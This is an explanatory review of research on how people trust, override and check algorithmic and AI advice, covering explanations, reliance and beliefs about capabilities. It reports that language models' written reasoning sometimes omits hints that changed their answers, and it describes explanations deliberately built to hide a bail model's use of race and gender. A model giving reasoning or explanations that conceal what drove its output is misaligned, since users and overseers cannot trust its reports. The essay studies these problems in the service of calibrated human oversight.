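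Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two. They conclude in their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist with AI assistance. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) include the same two considerations in a theory where the AI's contribution depends on how much information it adds to what the person already knows and on how badly the person combines the two.

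### After people see an algorithm fail

MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* uses the term for any reluctance to accept an algorithm's recommendations. The experiments that made the idea well known, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), studied the narrower question of how people respond to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

Participants in those experiments saw forecasts being made by a statistical model, a human, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the human's next forecasts would determine their pay. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

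Other work shows, however, that seeing an error does not reliably turn people against an algorithm. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes experiments from the late 1990s in which people agreed with an argument more when it supposedly came from an "expert system" than from a human, and continued to do so after seeing the system err. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that people in a financial-market experiment by Kormylo and colleagues (2025) were wary of algorithms at first, but that this wariness soon wore off.

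Interpretability may do little to protect trust from errors. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* summarises experiments in which people distrusted an AI after a single failure and interpretability had no significant effect on trust.

In many jobs, users also see errors that no forecaster could have avoided. Half of the bread shops had steady demand of 450 to 550 loaves a day, and the other half had demand that varied from 50 to 950. Someone who ordered 500 loaves every day would miss demand by an average of 25 loaves in a steady shop and 225 in a variable one. A sensible recommendation would therefore look badly wrong on most days in the variable shops.

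People in the variable shops followed more of the recommendations than those in the steady shops (48.3% against 37.5%), but rated their trust lower (3.82 against 4.82). Altintas and colleagues suggest that they had even less confidence in themselves. The published estimates imply that the gap in following recommendations was about 27 percentage points on the first day with advice and had disappeared by the last.

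### Showing the track record

Total earnings are a fairer test than a single day's orders, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a month. Participants who saw the algorithm's running total beside their own gave it the highest average trust rating of any group, 4.84, compared with 4.09 for those who saw only general information.

They followed 3 percentage points more of its recommendations than that group, which could easily be chance. Most or all of them also joined the experiment in September 2022, four months after the other groups, so differences between the participants may explain some of the difference in trust. The experiment is decent evidence that a track record improves people's opinion of an algorithm, but weak evidence that it leads them to follow more of the algorithm's recommendations.

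Feedback on people's own performance may do more than transparency to make them accept algorithms. Dargnies and colleagues (2024) asked 754 managers whether they wanted to hand a hiring decision to an algorithm. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that the share who did so rose from 34% to 50% when managers got feedback on how well they had hired. Overconfidence had made them reluctant to delegate. The workers being hired in the same experiment cared little whether the algorithm was transparent.

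In some workplaces, people can't get a reliable record of an algorithm's accuracy. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) use a mathematical model to show that people who make high-stakes decisions may never learn whether a machine is better than they are, because their own decisions determine which of its predictions anyone checks. If the chest-pain network recommends sending a patient to hospital and the doctor sends him home instead, she may never find out what was wrong with him.

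### Letting people change the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested a different remedy. Participants forecast how students would score on a standardised test, earned more for accurate forecasts, and chose between their own judgement and a model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, about three-quarters chose it. In a further experiment, about as many people chose the model when the limit was 2 points as when it was 10, so they seemed to want some control but not to care much how much they had.

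People who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, because their small changes did less harm than ignoring the model would have. This gain comes from more people choosing to use the model, so it may shrink or disappear where an employer already requires everyone to use it.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found a similar preference in a market experiment where participants set prices. Between 45% and 86% of them adopted an algorithm, depending on the version and the stage of the experiment. Adoption was always higher when the algorithm only recommended a price than when it set the price. Adoption also fell over time, especially when the algorithm set the price, so high adoption in the first week of a new system may not last.

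### When overriding pays at work

Tapestry's allocators did worse by overruling their simple model, but employees elsewhere have improved on an algorithm. In a field experiment at an American car-parts chain, Kesavan and colleagues (2025) let staff adjust the forecasts that fed the company's stocking algorithm, and profits rose by 4.92% on average. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that the adjustments helped most for high-margin products, products from large suppliers and products with little sales history. The last finding makes sense, because an algorithm that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, while an experienced employee may know which cars need it.

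*The Power of Disagreement* (2025), a field experiment on loan applications, found that human evaluators and an algorithm did better together than either did alone, whether or not the evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. The evaluators contributed most when they overrode recommendations that showed signs of contradiction, which gave them a reason to doubt those particular recommendations.

Workers don't always have such a reason. Liu and colleagues (2023) studied drivers for a ride-sharing platform that had begun to recommend where to wait for passengers. Drivers ignored the recommendation more often when it clashed with their own experience of a place at that hour, or when they saw other drivers doing something else. When a driver relies on his experience instead of the recommendation, the platform can't tell whether that experience is valuable private knowledge or just a memory of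 one good night. The influence of other drivers is social proof again, but here it led drivers away from the algorithm's recommendation.

People can also fail to follow advice without having rejected it. Garcia and colleagues (2025) studied hotel managers who received price recommendations and could keep their current prices with almost no effort. The managers had useful information that the algorithm lacked, but they updated prices so seldom that the hotels lost revenue. The algorithm exaggerated its recommendations to prompt more updates. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that handing pricing over entirely to the algorithm would have improved results substantially.

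Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe a similar attachment to the status quo in their study of clearance prices at the fashion retailer Zara, and attribute it to a lack of trust in the tool. At the hotels, the effort of changing a price seems enough to explain the attachment, and a clearer explanation of the algorithm would not have reduced that effort.

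## Whether explanations help people catch an AI system's errors

If the clinic keeps its neural network, it can still attach an explanation to each prediction, such as a list of the findings that raised or lowered the patient's probability of a heart attack. The explanations might persuade a doctor to accept more of the network's advice, whether it is right or wrong. They might also help her discriminate, so that she accepts more of the right advice and less of the wrong. Only better discrimination makes her reliance better calibrated. Most experiments have found far more persuasion than discrimination, but explanations have helped people catch errors in tasks where the explanations made the answer easy to check.

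### Persuasion and discrimination

Suppose a doctor who sees no explanations follows 70% of the network's right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises these figures to 80% and 60%, while a discriminating one changes them to 80% and 40%. Each recommendation is a yes or a no, so she gets the right answer whenever she rejects a wrong one.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Her accuracy if the network is right 88% of the time | Her accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
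|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 67.6% | 60% |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 60% | 75.2% | 60% |
| Discriminating explanation | 80% | 40% | 77.6% | 70% |

With the clinic's network, persuasion alone improves her accuracy by 7.6 points, although she catches fewer errors than before. In general, if people follow a share $d$ more of all the advice from an AI that is right with probability $q$, their accuracy changes by

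$$q \times d - (1 - q) \times d = (2q - 1)\,d$$

Following an AI more often raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped anyone spot a mistake. A clinic could get a larger gain by telling its doctors to follow the AI every time.

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows this pattern. Its 240 participants, who all had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. They saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. The researchers picked listings so that the advice was right for 75% of them. Some participants also got a written explanation, some saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, and some got both the explanation and the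 separate verdicts.

People who got both additions followed 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% among people who saw only the overall verdict. But they also followed more of the wrong advice, 64.6% compared with 56.2%. The gap between the two rates, a simple measure of discrimination, was therefore only slightly larger, at 12.8 points compared with 11.6. Right decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, and by the formula, about 4.5 of those 5.1 points came from people agreeing with the AI more. Every group would have done better by always following the AI.

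*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among six radiologists, who judged whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. For a third of the nodules, they saw only the model's estimate. For another third, they also saw its scores for features such as roundness and sharpness of the margin, and for the rest they saw the scores and example images. The model was wrong in half of the cases. The radiologists did best with the fullest explanations when the model was right and worst with them when it was wrong. Their confidence in the model tended to rise with the amount of explanation.

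Five of the six nevertheless thought the feature scores had helped them judge malignancy. Six people are too few for precise estimates. They were also working from a single flat image instead of the full scan they were used to, which may have made them easier to sway.

The best-known result of this kind comes from Bansal and colleagues (2021), who gave people highlighted words or written reasons along with an AI's answers. In Gallée and colleagues' summary, these explanations improved people's performance where the AI was right and worsened it where the AI was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

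The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is a partial exception, because its explanations raised RAIR with no clear drop in RSR.

### Explanations that conceal a fault

An explanation can also persuade people to trust a model that they would reject if they saw how it worked. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately produced such explanations. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend on bail. The students ruled out race and gender, and wanted the model to consider past jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

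They also wrote summaries of the model as short if-then rules. One summary left out race and gender and mentioned jail terms and missed court dates, yet it gave the same prediction as the model for 98.2% of defendants. Researchers call this rate of agreement fidelity and often treat it as a sign of an accurate explanation, but it compares only predictions. If a town's two racial groups live on opposite sides of a river, a rule about where people live gives the same predictions as a rule about race, so a summary can match the model every time and still be wrong about what the model uses.

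Next, 41 of the students each saw one description of the model and said whether they would trust it enough to deploy it.

| Description of the model | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|
| Its actual rules | 9.1% |
| A summary with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| A summary with none of these | 70% |
| A summary with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is large. A summary that revealed the use of race and gender (second row) put students off as effectively as the rules themselves, which is encouraging. But students who saw one of the other summaries had no way of knowing what it left out.

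Six more students used an interactive version that let them ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Asking questions may therefore help people catch errors, at least when they already suspect what is wrong.

An explanation can mislead even when it accurately reports what influenced an output. Suppose a filter flags a friendly message as offensive because it contains a swear word. Highlighting that word identifies the cause of the error, but it also draws the reader's attention to the only part of the message that looks offensive.

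Something like this may have happened in an experiment reported in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). The 286 people in the analysis each classified 15 tweets as offensive or not, then did so again with help from one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people saw the four words that had most influenced the classifier highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting.

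The classifier's accuracy affected people's reported trust more than highlighting did. Average trust scores ranged from 2.7 to 3.0 for the best classifier, from 2.2 to 2.6 for the middle one, and from 1.9 to 2.0 for the worst. Neither kind of highlighting raised trust in any of the three, and random highlighting lowered trust in the middle one.

People's behaviour did not match these scores. With the best classifier, people who saw the influential words gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one in 36% of the cases where they could have. The figure was 17% with random highlighting and 6% with none, although people who saw no highlighting reported the most trust. Each group had around 30 people, and each person had only about one such opportunity, so the result depends on very few people's choices. The pattern also didn't appear with the middle classifier, where the figures were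 12%, 13% and 11%.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People who accept an AI's wrong answers may be making a reasonable decision about effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer, or of doing the task themselves, against the risk of simply accepting it. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

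$$p \times V > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $V$ is the value of replacing a wrong answer with a right one, and $c$ is the cost of checking. If an AI errs 20% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents' worth of effort. An explanation can reduce overreliance by lowering $c$, but if reading it takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to bother. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit for this reason.

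They tested the idea with mazes that measured 10, 25 or 50 squares along each side. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in trial runs were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

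In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in the large mazes, but made no clear difference to overreliance in the small and medium ones. A highlighted route saves little work in a small maze, which people can solve by eye, but in a large maze following one is much quicker than finding the route yourself.

Four more studies varied the costs and benefits of checking:

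- Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace onto the maze themselves. They overrelied more than people with highlighting, and about as much as people with no explanation.
- In another version, the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, out of about 45 in total.
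- In a study of 114 people, overreliance was lower when a right answer paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent.
- Another 76 people chose between a higher payment without an explanation and a lower one with it. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for highlighting in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. A highlighted route through a maze does this very well because it proves the answer. If the route reaches the AI's chosen exit without crossing a wall, that exit is correct, even if the AI found it some other way.

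A list of weighted factors does much less. Suppose the clinic's network gives a patient a 70% chance of a heart attack and shows this breakdown:

| Factor | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Starting point for an average patient | 20% |
| Aged 68 | +15 points |
| Pain spreading to the left arm | +20 points |
| Abnormal heart trace | +25 points |
| Never smoked | −10 points |
| **Estimate** | **70%** |

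The doctor can use this list to catch some errors. She may notice that the patient is 48, that the heart trace belongs to somebody else, or that the list omits the fall he had yesterday. But even if the list is correct and complete, she can't use it to determine whether he is having a heart attack, because of 100 patients with the same entries, about 70 are and 30 are not. She needs a blood test to find out, just as she would have without the explanation.

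The difference comes from the task as well as the format. The drawing of the maze contains everything needed to identify the right exit, so a wrong answer always has a visible flaw. A medical record may not contain enough facts to settle the diagnosis, and then no explanation based on those facts can reveal which answers are wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that factor-based explanations don't necessarily help people judge whether a prediction is correct. Their own explanations always showed either the complete correct route or a route with an obvious break, but a real system might make mistakes that are harder to see.

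### Similar cases and separate verdicts

Showing people similar cases seems a promising alternative to listing factors, because people can compare the cases themselves. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* tested this with 274 people, who identified the species of bird in 12 photographs before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Seven of the 12 suggestions were right. One group saw which pixels had influenced the AI, a second saw the two most similar photographs from its training data, a third saw those two photographs with their influential pixels marked, and a fourth saw no explanation.

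| | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Influential pixels | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People shown similar photographs more often corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right (higher RAIR), but less often kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (lower RSR). These effects roughly cancelled out, and none of the explanations improved final accuracy. The researchers chose their comparisons after seeing the data and tested only one method of each type, so the result may not hold for other ways of choosing examples or marking pixels.

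Similar photographs did help people understand the AI in one sense. In a second task, participants saw explanations for four new photographs and guessed which species the AI had picked. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was of high quality, people who saw similar photographs guessed its choice correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only pixels. Yet this understanding didn't help them reject wrong suggestions in the first task.

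A likely reason is that an AI often confuses species that look alike. When it does, the photographs it rates as most similar to the bird resemble it closely, which makes the wrong species look right. Two pictures of sparrows make it easy to infer that the AI picked "sparrow", but they don't show how the bird differs from a sparrow. Examples of the species the person first had in mind might be more useful, though the experiment didn't test that.

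*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested showing people two separate AI verdicts on a car's price, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. The researchers expected this to help people catch errors, especially when the verdicts conflicted, since a conflict gives the buyer a reason to look more closely. People who saw the separate verdicts did follow correct advice more often (74.7% compared with 69.8%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% compared with 41.9%). The change came from listings on which the two verdicts agreed. Seeing a conflict didn't change people's decisions.

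The researchers conclude that people treat agreement as proof and make no use of disagreement. That is a little harsh on the participants, because in ordinary life agreement is good evidence. If two independent judges are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they are right 90% of the time when they agree. In this experiment, however, the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. It was therefore a mistake to trust agreement, but not to ignore disagreement. It remains an open question whether separate verdicts help when a conflict does signal an error, which is when a designer would want to show them.

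### Explanations, sources and reasoning from language models

Language models often explain their answers without being asked. These explanations are fluent and easy to follow, but they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they want to do, as separate from both of these qualities.

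Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Both results fit the cost-benefit account. With a source, readers can check the answer against something outside the model, and they can spot a contradiction about as easily as a route that goes through a wall. But a model can be wrong without contradicting itself, so a lack of contradictions is poor evidence that an answer is right.

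*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared the confidence implied by models' internal probabilities with people's confidence in the models' answers. People overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the extra text did not improve accuracy. The gap between people's confidence and the models' narrowed when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's uncertainty.

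Many assistants now also display written reasoning before the answer. This reasoning can omit factors that affected the answer, as the bail summary omitted race, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then often picked the first option for a new question and wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that newer models trained to reason at length still often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers.

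Displayed reasoning is still useful when readers can check each step themselves. Suppose a model calculates that a £10,000 loan at 5% simple interest costs £1,500 over three years. Anyone can redo the multiplication, so the text is useful even if the model got the figure some other way. But if the reasoning includes the claim that most economists expect rates to fall, readers have to look elsewhere to check it.

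Conversation logs give some idea of how often people question an AI system's answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly or agreed to release. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. About 29% of those replies asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the other replies, the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer.

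Users often had little to check. Nearly 32% of the answers appealed to an outside authority such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Some assistants display sources in separate panels that may be missing from the released records, so users probably saw more sources than the records show.

Biswas and Lin found that answers that expressed uncertainty or cited an authority tended to get more requests for evidence and more disputes. When people were looking for information, displayed reasoning was more strongly associated with disputes than with requests for evidence. The researchers did not control what users saw, so these patterns don't establish that the wording caused the reactions.

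We also can't tell from the logs whether users were right to question an answer, or whether those who said nothing checked it elsewhere. When a user asks "Are you sure?", the reply comes from the same assistant that made the claim. Biswas and Lin used a language model to label users' replies. In a sample of those it labeled as requests or disputes, a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many requests and disputes the model had missed.

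### Making people think before they accept advice

If people don't read explanations carefully, designers can try to make them. *Cognitive forcing* features interrupt quick acceptance of the AI's advice, for example by making people wait for it, ask for it, or answer before seeing it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested such features with a task about the nutritional content of meals. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

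The formula for persuasion also applies when people become less likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. If a forced pause led the clinic's doctors to follow ten percentage points less of the network's advice of every kind, they would follow 8.8 fewer right recommendations and 1.2 fewer wrong ones per 100 patients. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Pausing for thirty seconds for each of 60 patients would also take half an hour a day, and doctors who dislike the delay may stop using the network.

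Another approach is to adapt the explanation to the user's level of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, propose giving reasons for the AI's advice when trust is low and reasons against it when trust is high. They tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The adapted explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%.

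The method requires a continuous estimate of each user's trust, which is hard to get from someone who is busy with patients. A doctor may also be right to place high trust in an accurate network. She would then keep seeing arguments against recommendations that are mostly correct, and some of those arguments might convince her. Showing her supporting reasons only when her trust is low is a deliberate attempt to persuade her, which helps only when the advice is right.

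Designers could reduce these drawbacks by interrupting people only when the AI is likely to be wrong. If the network is right about only 40% of patients with a rare heart rhythm, doctors will make more accurate decisions about those patients by accepting fewer of its recommendations, even if they can't tell which ones are wrong. To find such a group, designers need to measure the network's accuracy on those patients separately, because an overall accuracy of 88% can easily hide the problem.

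## How a system's scope shapes beliefs about what it can do

The clinic's network only estimates the risk of a heart attack, so its designers can test it on different groups of patients and tell doctors where it fails. Suppose the doctors also get a general assistant that will summarise a record, translate a leaflet, check a drug dose or draft a letter to an insurer. Nobody can test it on everything a doctor might ask, so each doctor tries it on a few tasks, guesses from its successes and failures where else it will succeed, and hands over work accordingly. If it summarises three records well, a doctor may let it check doses, although good summaries are poor evidence that it can check doses correctly.

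A doctor using a narrow system has less to guess about what it can do. She doesn't have to wonder whether it can write letters, but she still has to work out which patients it will be wrong about.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step from observed answers to expected ones the *human generalization function*. It gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after they have seen its answer to another. These beliefs influence which questions people give the model, and so how well it performs in use:

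$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x)\,t(x)$$

Here $t(x)$ is 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $h(x)$ is that question's share of all the questions people give the model. An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance, so a model that can do more always scores at least as well, but that model can score worse when people choose the questions.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first can only do arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 problems of each of these three kinds. She correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it just those 100 problems and gets 100 right answers. She wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics, so she gives it all 300 and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.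 The second model is therefore less accurate in use (67% compared with 100%), although it can do everything the first can. It gives her 100 more right answers than the first model but also 100 wrong ones, so she is worse off with it if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people generalize. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any models. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

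With randomly chosen pairs of questions, people mostly didn't change their estimates. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a sitcom didn't help them judge its arithmetic. The researchers therefore collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They ended up with 18,972 examples.

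People's generalizations were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 with ten examples and 60% for a baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right. Failures seem to affect beliefs more than successes do. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

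### Did the more capable models do worse?

The researchers then compared these beliefs with the performance of eight language models. For each pair of questions, they used BERT to estimate what a person would believe after seeing the first answer, then checked whether the model got the second question right. The model scores $b$, the estimated belief, for a right answer and $\alpha(1-b)$ for a wrong one. The weight $\alpha$ represents how much harm a mistake does relative to the good a right answer does. People should therefore hand over a question only when they believe the chance of success is above $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% when $\alpha$ is 1 and 99% when $\alpha$ is 99.

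The researchers scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, so they use the models for too much and get worse results. In one of their examples, a large Llama-2 model correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped into, then failed on a nearly identical problem.

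The evidence for worse results is weaker than it looks. The gap in the last column is only 0.013, from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates. The scaling also removes most of the credit a model should get for making fewer mistakes. Suppose a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a weak one 400. People give the strong model a 65% chance of success on every question and the weak one 61%, and hand each model that percentage of the questions. The strong model then gives them 65 wrong answers and the weak one 366. Yet at the 99% threshold the strong model scores about 0.375 and the weak one 0.391. The results suggest that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models, but not that they would have been better off with a weaker model.

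### Mistakes that no person would make

People guess wrong about what an AI can do partly because they judge it as they would judge another person. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and how hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

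In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. After 60 such decisions, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each type. Giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI was the best choice, with an expected 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI.

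When the AI had a name and a humanlike presentation, 34% of people gave it every problem and 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a neutral black box, the figures were 15% and 73%. Dreyfuss and Raux think that people who treat ability as a single quantity see the AI do better on hard problems, conclude that it is more able, and expect it to do better on easy ones too. Presenting the AI as a black box made people less likely to assume this.

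*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. People may also assume an AI is like themselves, a tendency that *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) calls self-projection. Such misjudgements could matter at work. The latter paper describes a well-known study in which management consultants with access to GPT-4 could do worse than those without it on a task just outside what the model did well. The study's researchers named the uneven limit of the model's abilities the "jagged technological frontier".

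People make these inferences even about a system that covers a narrow subject. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that only answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

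Participants who saw the unreasonable errors lost much more trust. Of these, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable errors, and 1.3% used it, compared with 3.3%. Most of Dewey's answers were in fact very useful. Its scope was narrow, but parents could word a question in many ways and couldn't know which wordings would cause errors.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

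Nobody appears to have repeated the survey by Vafa and colleagues with models from 2025 or 2026, so the ranking in the table may not hold for current systems. Newer studies have examined parts of the mechanism, and their results are more mixed.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on an AI more than errors on hard tasks. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, and would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

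Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This differs from what Dreyfuss and Raux found, possibly because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, which made it easy to see where the tool failed even when the pattern was strange. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI that fails in unhumanlike ways as long as they can predict the failures. Easy errors did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than hard ones did, so the mechanism was still present.

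People's bids also responded weakly to the tool's record. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as before, and who didn't mind the risk, should have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on its record. That is a drop of 20 cents between the best and worst records, but actual bids fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted themselves as much as the AI.

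People trust a familiar general assistant more for some tasks than for others. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. The students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and least for entertainment and generating citations. Those who trusted its citations more also tended to trust it more overall, and this link was closer than for any other task. One student who had discovered that its references didn't exist said he could no longer trust it "for more complex situations", extending a real weakness to tasks that have little to do with references. These are self-reports from one university, and they don't show what the students did with the answers.

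According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), practitioners may see a model do well on benchmarks and expect the same gains on untested tasks. The paper also cites 2019 research on the opposite mistake, in which consumers discounted algorithms' advice on tasks that seemed subjective, even where algorithms often did better than people.

### Errors that follow a rule

The Anthis experiment suggests that people can cope with an AI's errors if the errors follow a pattern people can learn. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies this directly. It defines a system's *error boundary* as the line between the cases the system gets right and those it gets wrong, and describes two properties that should make the boundary easier to learn. A boundary is *parsimonious* if a short rule describes it, such as "wrong for young patients with low blood pressure".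 It is *non-stochastic* if the rule always holds. If the system is right for one in ten of those patients, the boundary is more stochastic, and users can't be sure the rule will hold for a given patient.

Participants played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button to get the correct answer, which earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Players could not recognise defects themselves, so the only useful thing they could learn was when Marvin made mistakes.

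For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After several more mistakes, the player worked out that colour didn't matter, and made the right decision almost every time from about the 45th round.

Players scored higher when one rule (for example, "red and square") described Marvin's errors than when two rules were needed ("red and square, or small and circular"). Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because more features could have explained the errors. Players also scored higher when the rules were reliable. Each version had only 25 players. The researchers excluded the quarter with the worst scores, so the results describe people who were paying attention.

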